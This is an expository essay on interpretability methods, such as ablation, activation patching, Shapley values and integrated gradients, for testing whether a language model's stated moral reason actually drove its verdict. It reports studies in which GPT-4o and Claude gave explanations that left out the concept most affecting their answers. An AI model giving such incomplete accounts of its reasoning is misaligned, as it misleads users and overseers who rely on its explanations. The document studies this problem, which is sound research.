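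A researcher can't test every combination of units in a language model, but she doesn't need to if she has already located a few considerations. If four considerations don't affect one another, she can test every combination of them with 16 runs of the model, and ten would take 1,024. Finding the considerations and removing them without changing anything else is the difficult part.

For larger problems, Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random samples. Their method gives each candidate a graded score, averaged over many choices of what to change and what to hold fixed. Sampling can miss a dependence that appears only in a rare combination, and in the worst case, finding one takes as much computation as a full search.

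### What plain necessity is good for

The simple removal test is still useful. Mueller thinks researchers should keep using counterfactual tests but interpret them more carefully. Many rival theories of causation arose because it is hard to find out what would have happened otherwise, for example in medicine, where nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. But a researcher can rerun a network as often as she likes, changing one thing each time.

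A plain removal test also answers a practical question that Halpern's definition doesn't. Suppose a hospital begins asking patients to waive confidentiality towards their employers and wants to know whether its model will then advise doctors to tell the employers. Confidentiality was part of a cause of the model's earlier advice to stay silent. But with the original weights, the model would still advise silence after the waiver, provided the patient still refused and the concern for trust remained. A manager who had read "because of confidentiality" would be wrong to expect the advice to change, and a removal test would have shown this. A user who argued to the model that nobody spoke in confidence would also fail to change its verdict.

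To make such predictions, the hospital should use the replacement that means "confidentiality is not at stake" and let the later parts of the network respond normally. Holding backup heads fixed would help it learn what produced the old verdict but could mislead it about the new one. It also needs to run the test on many cases, because the next patient's epilepsy may put colleagues at a risk of 4 instead of 3, and confidentiality would then decide the verdict.

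The hospital could often test whether confidentiality affects the verdict by editing the prompts and reading the answers, without looking inside the model. But in the experiments by Libert and colleagues, rewording alone drastically changed some models' verdicts, so a changed answer may be due to the new wording rather than the missing confidentiality. Intervening on the activations leaves the wording unchanged, which is worth the extra trouble if the researcher can remove confidentiality without removing much else.

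## Sufficiency: would the reason produce the verdict by itself?

Removing a reason shows whether the verdict can occur without it. A researcher needs a sufficiency test to find out whether the reason could have produced the verdict, given a stated background. There are two ways to run one.

In a restoration test, also called denoising, she runs the model on a version of the case without the reason (the corrupt run) while copying in only the reason's activation from a run on the original case (the clean run), and checks whether the original verdict returns. In noising, she does the reverse and copies an activation from the corrupt run into the clean one, as in a removal test that takes its replacement from a matching case. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as testing what is sufficient to restore a behaviour and noising as testing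 what is necessary to maintain it.

In a circuit-only test, she keeps just the parts of the network that she thinks carry the reason to the verdict (the circuit) and ablates everything else. This is more demanding than a restoration test, which leaves intact whatever processing the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts that ask which country a leader governs, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the parts that deal with the person but misses any part that only makes the answer a country. A circuit without the missed parts would probably fail by itself.

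### Measuring recovery

Researchers usually report the result of a restoration test as a fraction:

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is the score for "do not tell" in one of the runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the score to the clean run's level. Recovery is above 1 if the patched run scored higher than the clean run, and negative if the patch lowered the score instead of raising it.

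*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses this formula but makes the denominator always positive, so a high value means a more correct answer even when the model was originally wrong. The original formula is better for testing a stated reason, because the aim is to explain the model's verdict, whether or not it was good.

In a real network, the score is usually the logit difference, the raw score for one answer minus that for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because a network's parts mostly add to raw scores. Adding 2 to a raw score might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice between the two measures changed which words in a prompt looked most important.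 The logit difference can also mislead. If the corrupt run strongly favours "tell", a patch that merely damages the model may narrow the gap between the two raw scores, which looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

### Putting confidentiality back

In the epilepsy example, the clean score is 4. The table shows what happens when the researcher restores confidentiality, with its weight of 3, to four different corrupt runs.

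| Considerations in the corrupt run | Score before | Score after | Recovery | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | do not tell |
| Risk to colleagues | −3 | 0 | 0.43 | tell |
| Risk, damage to trust | −1 | 2 | 0.60 | do not tell |
| Risk, damage to trust, the patient's refusal | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | do not tell |

When confidentiality is weighed against only the risk, the score is 3 − 3 = 0, so confidentiality fails the sufficiency test. It passes when nothing opposes it, but so would the patient's refusal or the damage to trust, since each would bring the score to 2 by itself.

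A careful researcher would probably try the comparison in the last row first, because its two runs differ only in confidentiality. Recovery is perfect, but the corrupt run's verdict was already "do not tell" before she restored anything. The test can show that confidentiality is enough for the verdict only if the corrupt run ends in "tell".

The claim "confidentiality was enough" is therefore incomplete until the researcher says what else was present. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) defines sufficiency more strictly: a set of arguments is sufficient only if it guarantees the conclusion whatever the status of the other arguments. Confidentiality alone doesn't meet this standard, but any two of the considerations against telling do, because the lightest pair weighs 4 and the risk weighs 3. This guarantee covers only the considerations in the example,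 and a court order to disclose the epilepsy might still outweigh all of them.

The right background depends on what the stated reason means. Someone who asks whether the doctor may tell, given the danger to colleagues, will probably take "no, because of confidentiality" to mean that confidentiality outweighs the danger. To test that, the researcher should leave the danger in place and remove the other two considerations against telling. In the example, confidentiality and the danger have equal weight, so the claim is narrowly false.

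Recovery above 1 usually means that the researcher has left out something that opposed the verdict. If she starts with none of the four considerations and restores the three against telling, the score is 7 and recovery is 7/4 = 1.75. Heimersheim and Nanda call such opposing parts an unsolved problem, because a researcher who finds half of the supporting parts and none of the opposing ones may seem to have explained everything. In the example, restoring only the refusal and the damage to trust gives a score of 4 and a recovery of exactly 1, because the two missing considerations, the stated reason and the only one opposing the verdict, each weigh 3 and cancel out.

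### AND gates and OR gates

Noising and denoising can find different parts of the same network. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with an example in which parts A and B feed part C, which feeds the output.

In an AND gate, C is active only if A and B both are. For example, C might stand for "telling would reveal a secret", which requires that the patient spoke in confidence (A) and that the employer doesn't already know (B). Noising either A or B switches C off, so noising finds all three parts. Denoising A or B alone doesn't switch C back on, because the other is still corrupt, so denoising finds only C.

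In an OR gate, C is active if either A or B is. C might stand for "the patient wants this kept quiet", which the model could infer from the confidence (A) or from the refusal (B). Denoising either A or B switches C on, so denoising reveals all three parts. Noising only one of them has no effect, because the other keeps C active, so noising reveals only C. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. A restoration test can therefore reveal some of the redundant causes that a removal test misses.

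They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the score for "Prize". With random words as the corrupt prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier steps.

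This test can mistake a verdict for a moral reason. Near the end of a network there may be a unit that is active whenever the model is about to answer "do not tell". Copying its activation would restore the verdict in almost any corrupt run, even though the unit represents the verdict rather than a reason for it. One safeguard is to take the activation thought to represent confidentiality from a case where there is a confidence but the model answers "tell", such as the case where confidentiality is the only consideration weighed against the risk. If that activation still pushes other runs towards "do not tell", it isn't just representing that verdict.

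### ADDER gates and incomplete circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, which outputs the sum of its inputs. Noising and denoising can each find all of its inputs, because each input changes the sum regardless of the others.

| Gate | Noising one input at a time | Denoising one input at a time |
|---|---|---|
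| AND | finds every input | can miss inputs |
| OR | can miss inputs | finds every input |
| ADDER | finds every input | finds every input |

The score in the epilepsy case is an ADDER gate, but the verdict isn't, because it depends only on whether the score is above 0. If there were no risk to colleagues, any one of the three considerations against telling would be enough for silence, as in an OR gate. If the risk weighed 6, silence would need all three, as in an AND gate. With the actual weight of 3, silence needs any two of them.

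A researcher who looks only at the verdict will then miss all three considerations, whether she removes or restores them one at a time. Removing any one leaves the original verdict unchanged, as before. Restoring any one to a run that contains only the risk gives a score of at most 0, so the verdict stays "tell". If she looks at the score instead, she finds effects of 3, 2 and 2 in both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that all-or-nothing measures can hide important contributors, although they think such measures are suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

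Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output when everything else is ablated, and complete if removing it from the model ruins the output. They prove that the smallest faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

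A circuit can pass the circuit-only test and still leave out a consideration that mattered just as much as one it includes. If confidentiality and the patient's refusal feed an OR gate, a circuit with only the refusal will reproduce the verdict, and a researcher who prefers small circuits might conclude that confidentiality was superfluous. Another search could keep confidentiality and drop the refusal, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tests connections or on its random starting values.

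To remedy this, Chen and colleagues search in both directions at once, combining noising and denoising. They tested the combined search in GPT-2 Small on three tasks: completing the sentences about names, choosing a year later than a given one, and matching a pronoun to its noun. Removing the circuits it found damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less when the search was repeated from 30 random starting points. When kept by themselves, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits did, and circuits found by denoising alone did worse. Chen and colleagues therefore concede that their contribution is mainly theoretical.

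They also used the two searches to sort connections into gates. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two circuits are similar in size, because a noising circuit that is too large would make some ADDER connections look like AND connections. In the task about names, OR gates almost always joined parts that did the same job, while AND gates usually joined parts that did different jobs. Completing a sentence with a name is very different from weighing a patient's secret against a danger, but if moral verdicts worked the same way, an OR gate would more often join two copies of confidentiality than confidentiality and the patient's refusal.

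### Three levels of causal question

Even a successful restoration is easy to overstate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make causal claims that are stronger than their evidence. They use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels:

- Association: does a pattern of activations tend to accompany verdicts of silence?
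- Intervention: does changing the pattern change the verdicts, typically on average over many prompts?
- Counterfactual: for this particular prompt, would changing the pattern have changed the verdict?

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. A linear probe, for example, gives evidence only of association. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as being at a higher level than the method supported. They inferred the level of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which authors may use loosely, so the finding is more about wording than about error.

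In one of their case studies, a researcher patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and reports that she has found "the mechanism". Her experiment shows only that intervening on those components is enough to shift the model's outputs on average. Calling them the mechanism also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other components would do. In the third row of the epilepsy table, restoring confidentiality changes "tell" to "do not tell". Restoring the patient's refusal instead would also change it, giving a score of −1 + 2 = 1, and the original verdict doesn't need confidentiality.

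Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions but doubt this is enough. Whether a component was necessary for a particular output is a counterfactual question, and they write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That is doubtful for a neural network, because a researcher can rerun it with only one thing changed.

Their appendix defines the counterfactual output as the one the model would have produced under the intervention, with all other external factors held fixed. For a language model, those factors are the prompt, the parameters and any random numbers used to pick words. A researcher with access to the model can hold them fixed, ablate one activation and run the prompt again, which produces the counterfactual output as the appendix defines it. Necessity for a single prompt is therefore easier to establish than an average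 effect, which takes many such runs.

Averages can even hide effects that are visible in single runs. If ablating a component changes the verdict from silence to "tell" for 20 prompts and from "tell" to silence for another 20, the average effect is zero, although the ablation changed 40 verdicts. Joshi and colleagues are right that an average doesn't settle any one of those cases, but the researcher already has the individual runs she averaged.

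Other parts of their argument still hold. A claim of necessity does require a model of what is held fixed, because a researcher has to decide whether to let backup heads respond to the ablation. The rerun also tests an activation, while the stated reason is about confidentiality. If the activation represents both confidentiality and embarrassment, the rerun settles the counterfactual about the activation but not the one about confidentiality. A result for one prompt also doesn't show what the model would do with the next patient.

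### What steering leaves out

In another case study from Joshi and colleagues' paper, researchers steer a model along a direction for some value, see the outputs shift as expected, and conclude that the model uses that value in its decisions. As with the moral foundation vectors, this result shows that the value can change verdicts, but not that it affected the particular verdict being explained.

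The difference is clearest if the score responds in a straight line. Suppose each unit of the confidentiality direction adds s to the score for silence. If the researcher adds α units, then

change from steering = s × α

But what confidentiality contributed to the original verdict is

original contribution = s × a

where a is the amount of the direction that the prompt itself produced, compared with a matching case without a confidence. Steering reveals s and says nothing about a.

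Suppose a model never represented the fact that the patient spoke in confidence, so a is 0, and a tendency to refuse medical questions produced the whole score of 4. If s is 1, subtracting 5 units of confidentiality changes the score to −1 and the verdict to "tell". This would seem to prove that confidentiality kept the model silent, even though it contributed nothing to the original score. A restoration test would avoid this mistake because it transfers only the amount of confidentiality present in the original run. Here the clean and corrupt runs would have the same amount, so the patch would have no effect.

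Joshi and colleagues add that a steering vector may mix several concepts, or may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They think stronger evidence would include showing that the same vector works on new kinds of text and that interventions on it combine properly with the rest of the model's calculation.

### Combining necessity and sufficiency

Since each criterion misses something, several researchers have proposed measuring both. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two probabilities over a chosen set of cases:

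probability of sufficiency = P(verdict | reason present)

probability of necessity = P(reason present | verdict)

These differ from Pearl's measures, which ask how often a verdict would change if someone added or removed the reason. In the epilepsy example, each of the four considerations can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible cases. Eleven of them end in "do not tell". If all 16 are equally likely, the results for confidentiality are:

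| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Watson and colleagues) | cases with a confidence that end in silence | 7 of 8 |
| Necessity (Watson and colleagues) | silent cases that include a confidence | 7 of 11 |
| Sufficiency (Pearl) | "tell" cases without a confidence that would change if it were added | 3 of 4 |
| Necessity (Pearl) | silent cases with a confidence that would change if it were removed | 3 of 7 |

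Among the silent cases with a confidence, removing it would change fewer than half the verdicts, so a necessity of 7 in 11 doesn't mean that silence usually depends on confidentiality. Pearl's version is closer to what people want to know about a stated reason. The patient's refusal and the damage to trust get the same four results as confidentiality, even though they weigh less, because all four measures use only the verdicts.

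The method that Watson and colleagues built on their definitions is more informative than the separate probabilities. A user sets a threshold for sufficiency, and the program returns the smallest sets of factors that meet it and the share of matching verdicts those sets cover. If the risk is always present and the threshold is 100%, the smallest sets are the three pairs of considerations against telling, which together cover every silent case. So "any two of these three considerations" describes how the example works better than any statement about confidentiality alone.

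Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, instead combine the two criteria in one number. For a set of features S,

combined = α × |original − only S| + (1 − α) × |without S − baseline|

The terms are the model's outputs with everything present, with only S, with everything except S, and with nothing. Lower values are better, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much sufficiency counts relative to necessity. Necessity is stricter here than in the but-for test because removing S has to bring the output close to the baseline, not just change it.

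Their 2024 preprint tests this on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the smallest sufficient region covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary region included at least part of every bleed. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient region might think the network had missed the other bleeds. Several established explanation methods also found regions that were sufficient but not necessary. The combined measure found regions that were both, though they were larger.

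The combined measure adds no information when applied to the score in the epilepsy case. With only confidentiality, the score is 3, which is 1 away from the original 4. Without confidentiality, it is 1, which is 1 away from the baseline of 0. The two distances are always equal when considerations add up, because both measure the total weight of the considerations outside S. The measure becomes useful when the output is the verdict, counted as 1 for silence and 0 for telling. Confidentiality then has a distance of 0 for sufficiency and 1 for necessity, so it would be enough if nothing opposed it, but it isn't necessary for the verdict.

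The smallest sets with a distance of 0 on both counts are again the three pairs, which are also the causes under Halpern's definition. One pair is the patient's refusal and the damage to trust. A program that stopped at that pair would report a perfect explanation that leaves out confidentiality, and its report would be the same if the stated reason had been the employer's dislike of paperwork instead of confidentiality. To tell these two reasons apart, a researcher has to find all the smallest sets, as Halpern's definition requires.

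## Share of attribution: how much of the verdict the reason accounts for

With the original weights, tests based only on the verdict give the same result for confidentiality, the patient's refusal and the damage to trust, although confidentiality weighs more. The difference can show up in an attribution share, which is the fraction of the verdict, or of the score behind it, that a method credits to one consideration.

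### Three ways to compute a share

The simplest is direct contribution. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, write this as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the list of activations for one word after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mₗ is what the rest of the layer adds. The model reads its scores from the last total. Apart from a rescaling step, a researcher can therefore split the score into one term for each part:

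direct contribution of part i = u · oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the part's output, and u is the direction that represents the model's score for "do not tell" minus its score for "tell". The terms add up to this difference, so shares are easy to calculate. But if an early head detects the confidence and a later head responds by adding 3 to the difference, this method attributes all 3 to the later head.

Integrated gradients trace the effect back to the inputs. A gradient is the change in the output per small change in one input, and it can mislead where a response has levelled off. In the earlier example of two heads that each add 4 to a logistic unit, the slope at the actual input is about 0.0003, so the gradient suggests that neither head matters. Integrated gradients instead average the slope over the whole route from a baseline to the actual input:

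IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In this formula, f is the output, x is the actual inputs, x′ is the baseline inputs, and j is the index of a single input. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. If the baseline is 0 for both heads, the unit's output rises from 0.5 to 0.9997, and each head gets half of the increase, about 0.25.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. A researcher adds the considerations one at a time, notes how much the output changes when consideration i arrives, and averages this over every possible order:

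φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of considerations that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of considerations in S, n is the total number, and v(S) is the output when only those in S are present. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number (3! = 3 × 2 × 1), with 0! defined as 1. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the considerations in which exactly the members of S come before i.

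To calculate v(S), the researcher must decide what "absent" means, as in an ablation. She can draw values for the absent considerations independently of those present, or she can infer likely values from those present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Suppose a model adds 3 when confidentiality is at stake and ignores trust, and that half of all cases involve both considerations and half involve neither. In a case that involves both, the independent rule gives confidentiality 1.5 (3 minus the average of 1.5) and trust 0. The inferring rule gives each of them 0.75, because if trust is at stake, confidentiality must be too. A study of faithfulness needs the independent rule, because the inferring rule gives credit to trust, which this model never uses.

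### A share of what?

In the epilepsy example, the score is a plain sum, so when the baseline is the absence of each consideration, all three methods return the original weights: 3, 2 and 2 for silence, and −3 for the risk to colleagues. Confidentiality's share also depends on the denominator, which these methods don't specify.

| Denominator | Total | Confidentiality's share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for silence | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3/7 (43%) |
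| All pushes in either direction | 7 + 3 = 10 | 3/10 (30%) |
| Net score | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3/4 (75%) |

A consideration's share of the net score can exceed 100%, and it can change even when the consideration's weight doesn't. Here, the three supporting considerations together account for 175% of the net score and the risk for −75%. If the risk weighed 6, the net score would be 1 and confidentiality would account for 300% of it, though its weight would still be 3. The net score may look like the natural choice because Shapley values and integrated gradients are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output.

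Confidentiality's share of the support would stay at 3/7 however great the risk, so it is a poor guide to how close the decision was, but a good way to compare a stated reason with unstated reasons on the same side. Its share of all pushes would fall to 3/13 if the risk weighed 6. This share is useful for finding how much of the deliberation the stated reason covers. Any of the three shares can be useful, but "confidentiality accounts for 75%" means little without its denominator.

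### Dividing the verdict instead of the score

A researcher may want to divide the verdict itself, counting silence as 1 and telling as 0. Suppose the risk is present from the start and the researcher adds the three supporting considerations one at a time. Whatever the order, one of them changes the verdict from "tell" to "do not tell" and gets all the credit.

| Order of arrival | Tips the verdict if risk weighs 3 | Tips the verdict if risk weighs 4 |
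|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, refusal, trust | refusal | refusal |
| Confidentiality, trust, refusal | trust | trust |
| Refusal, confidentiality, trust | confidentiality | confidentiality |
| Refusal, trust, confidentiality | trust | confidentiality |
| Trust, confidentiality, refusal | confidentiality | confidentiality |
| Trust, refusal, confidentiality | refusal | confidentiality |

If the risk weighs 3, any two considerations are enough, so whichever comes second tips the verdict. Each comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 of the attribution. If the risk weighs 4, the refusal and the damage to trust together only bring the score to 0, which is not enough. Confidentiality then tips the verdict in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, while the other two get 1/6 each.

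If the risk weighs 5, silence needs all three considerations, so the last to arrive always tips the verdict and each gets 1/3 again. Confidentiality's share of the verdict rises and falls as the danger grows, while its share of the support stays at 3/7. The Shapley value over the verdict measures how often a consideration would be decisive rather than how much it weighs. It also depends on treating the risk as background. If the risk is included in the orders of arrival, each supporting consideration gets 5/12 and the risk gets −1/4.

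Integrated gradients divide the same verdict differently. They need a smooth output, so we assume the verdict climbs steeply from 0 to 1 as the score passes 0 instead of jumping. The three considerations grow together along the straight path from no support to full support, each moving the score in proportion to its weight. Confidentiality gets about 3/7 and the others about 2/7 each, whether the risk weighs 3, 4 or 5. Both methods are complete, yet they disagree about a case with no hidden facts. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

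### What a stated reason leaves out

Attribution shares are especially useful for exposing omissions. Suppose the model has also learned to avoid anything that might create legal liability, and that this adds a weight of 12 towards silence, bringing the score to 16. The answer still gives confidentiality as the reason, and that reason is real because confidentiality still contributes 3. But confidentiality supplies only 3/19 of the support for silence, while liability supplies 12/19. A user who disputed the confidentiality claim would be addressing less than a sixth of what favoured silence.

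A removal test could miss this, because the verdict would stay the same without liability. With a complete method, a researcher could tell that something was missing even if nobody had thought of liability. The four known considerations add up to 4 and the score is 16, so 12 points are unaccounted for. The researcher still wouldn't know what was missing, and there would be no gap if two omitted considerations cancelled each other out.

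In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions in the explanations that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for their answers. They used a language model to change or remove one concept at a time in the questions, then measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. They compared this shift with how often the explanations implied that the concept had influenced the answer.

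One question described a rich man and a low-income man who were helping with a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing and never their wealth. On a scale where 0 means no change in the answers, the tasks had an effect of 0.03 and wealth had an effect of 0.64. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about the men's wealth, the model frequently picked the man who had asked for help. They infer that safety training had taught it to avoid such choices when a question mentions social identity. The ambiguity that its explanations cited was real, but they left out the concept that affected the answer most.

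In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer of any concept (0.32). They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10). These effects are not shares of the verdict, since they need not add up to a fixed total. Changing one concept at a time can also miss the effects of concepts that back each other up. The effects are still good evidence of omission, because a concept with a large effect clearly mattered.

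Matton and colleagues also summarise faithfulness as a correlation between how much each concept affects a model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.75 on 30 social bias questions and between 0.30 and 0.50 on 30 medical questions, with wide margins of uncertainty. A model can score well and still leave out an influential concept. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question but mentioned wealth in only 2% of its explanations, even though wealth had about three-quarters as large an effect as the men's tasks.

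### How large a share is enough?

One could call a reason faithful if its share passes a threshold, such as half. Confidentiality would fail with 3/7 of the support but pass with 3/4 of the net score. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the considerations. If she splits confidentiality into keeping a promise and respecting privacy, each may have half its weight, and neither would pass on any of the three denominators. A hospital might reasonably choose a threshold based on how much omission it will tolerate, but nothing about the model makes half the right one.

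Ranking the considerations avoids the need for percentages. A stated reason might count as faithful if no unstated consideration on the same side contributes more. Confidentiality passes this test in the original example and fails it once liability is present, which matches what most people would take "because of confidentiality" to imply. But the test doesn't measure the size of the lead, and its result also depends on how the researcher groups the considerations. If she combines the refusal and the damage to trust under "respect for patients", their combined weight is 4 and confidentiality drops to second place.

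Rankings also depend on the method. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to none of the smallest sets that explain the prediction. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features vary together, as confidentiality and damage to trust often do, no ranking can order every pair, be true to each model, and stay the same across models. This is because equally good models can rank such features differently. A researcher can still rank the considerations in one model, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the ranking will stay the same after retraining.

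The most demanding option is to have the model state how much each consideration counted and compare its answers with the measured shares. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something similar on non-moral choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 invented characters, such as a Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and these weights never appeared in the training examples. The team used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

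The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not used in those examples. For the original models, which had never seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what people usually want.

A high correlation doesn't require the reported proportions to match the true ones. If a model reports weights of 3, 2 and 2 and the true weights are 30, 2 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the report gives the first consideration 43% of the support and its true share is 88%. A stricter test would compare the shares directly, but someone would have to decide how large a discrepancy to allow. Most moral answers don't state proportions at all, so this test would often require more precision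 than the answer offers.

### Average effects and single verdicts

The weights that Plunkett and colleagues measured describe a policy over many choices. Ceiling height may matter a great deal to Macbeth overall but contribute nothing to his choice between two flats with equally high ceilings. A model built specifically for moral dilemmas shows that the same distinction matters for moral verdicts.

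*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) describes a network trained on data from the Moral Machine, an online project in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it has only two layers and about 104,000 parameters. It receives counts of each type of person or animal in each of two groups, along with details such as crossing signals, rather than text. It matched people's choices in about 77% of new scenarios.

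The team then generated 20,000 scenarios and estimated how much each type's presence in a group changed the probability that the network favoured that group, allowing for group size. On average, a pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, a child in a stroller by 11 and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. Ordinary men and women had almost no effect.

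These averages describe the network's general tendencies, but they don't explain any particular verdict. A criminal's average effect of −10 points contributes nothing to a choice between two groups without criminals. Across the 16 equally likely versions of the epilepsy case, confidentiality raises the chance of silence from 4/8 to 7/8, an average effect of 3/8. In the actual case, removing confidentiality doesn't change the verdict, though it supplies 3/7 of the support. All of these figures are correct, but the average alone doesn't explain why the model advised silence about this patient.

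Goel and colleagues also calculated shares for a single verdict, a choice between three men and three criminals. They combined the network's attention (how strongly it draws on each input) with gradients, kept only the positive results and scaled them to add up to 1. The input for criminals got 0.27, far more than any other they report. The inputs for male and female doctors got 0.03 each and the input for men only 0.01, although the scenario contained three men and no doctors. An even split across the 46 inputs would give each about 0.02, so the small shares may be little more than noise. The 0.27 is a share of positive relevance under one method, and removing the criminals might change the output by a quite different proportion.

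The share reported in the same study depends heavily on the denominator. Removing a group of 45 units lowered the network's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on a test derived from the network's own moral preferences. Goel and colleagues divide this drop by the 14.4 points by which the network beat chance, which gives the group a "causal share" of 8.3%. Dividing by the full accuracy of 92.1% would have given 1.3%.

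### Comparing the answer with its explanation

Yeo and colleagues use attribution to check whether the same internal activations drive the answer and the explanation, rather than whether the stated reason has a large share. They call this measure Causal Faithfulness.

For each question, they replace a few words so that the correct answer changes. They then run a restoration test for every word position and layer, recording how much each one raises the probability of the original answer. This produces a table of effects, C_answer. They make a second table, C_explanation, by measuring the effects on the words of the explanation and averaging over those words. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

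Causal Faithfulness = (C_answer · C_explanation) / (‖C_answer‖ × ‖C_explanation‖)

The formula multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of each table. A score of 1 means the effects have the same pattern, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

Yeo and colleagues tested six models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with a base version and a version trained to follow instructions at each of three sizes (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). They used 100 examples from each of three collections: multiple-choice questions about common sense, pairs of sentences that either agree or conflict, and statements that may be nonsensical.

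The instruction-trained version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons. On the nonsensical statements, for example, the 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.40. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the base models' prompts included three worked examples before each question and the other models' prompts included none. The highest score in the study was only 0.51. Models with higher scores also tended to give explanations that GPT-4o rated as more plausible, though Yeo and colleagues urge caution because they had so few models.

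A similar measure that uses Shapley values gave very different results, scoring the smallest base model 0.82 on the nonsensical statements, where Causal Faithfulness was −0.06. Yeo and colleagues attribute the difference to the Shapley method, which tests combinations of words unlike the model's normal input. As evidence, they report that patching assigned more importance to the replaced words than to the other words in nearly 95% of cases, while the Shapley method often did not. This comparison favours patching, because the patching experiment measures recovery from replacing those same words.

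Even perfect agreement wouldn't establish that an explanation is faithful, because the measure doesn't take into account what the explanation means. The words that trigger the crude habit of refusal, "doctor" and "employer", might also prompt the model to write about confidentiality. The two tables could then match closely even if confidentiality had no influence on the verdict. The explanations in the study also came after the answers, so a model could build a justification from whatever had led to its answer. Low agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, since writing a sentence takes grammatical and other work that choosing an answer doesn't. The measure is best treated as a warning sign, because an explanation is unlikely to describe the activations that drove the answer accurately if those activations had no effect on it.

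### Impossibility results and replies

People often want to use attributions to predict what the model would do if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot guarantee correct predictions. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

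Suppose a user sees only the attributions and must decide which of two descriptions correctly states how the model responds when one feature changes slightly. Her specificity is her worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and her sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

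Tossing a coin does just as well, since it gives 0.5 for both.

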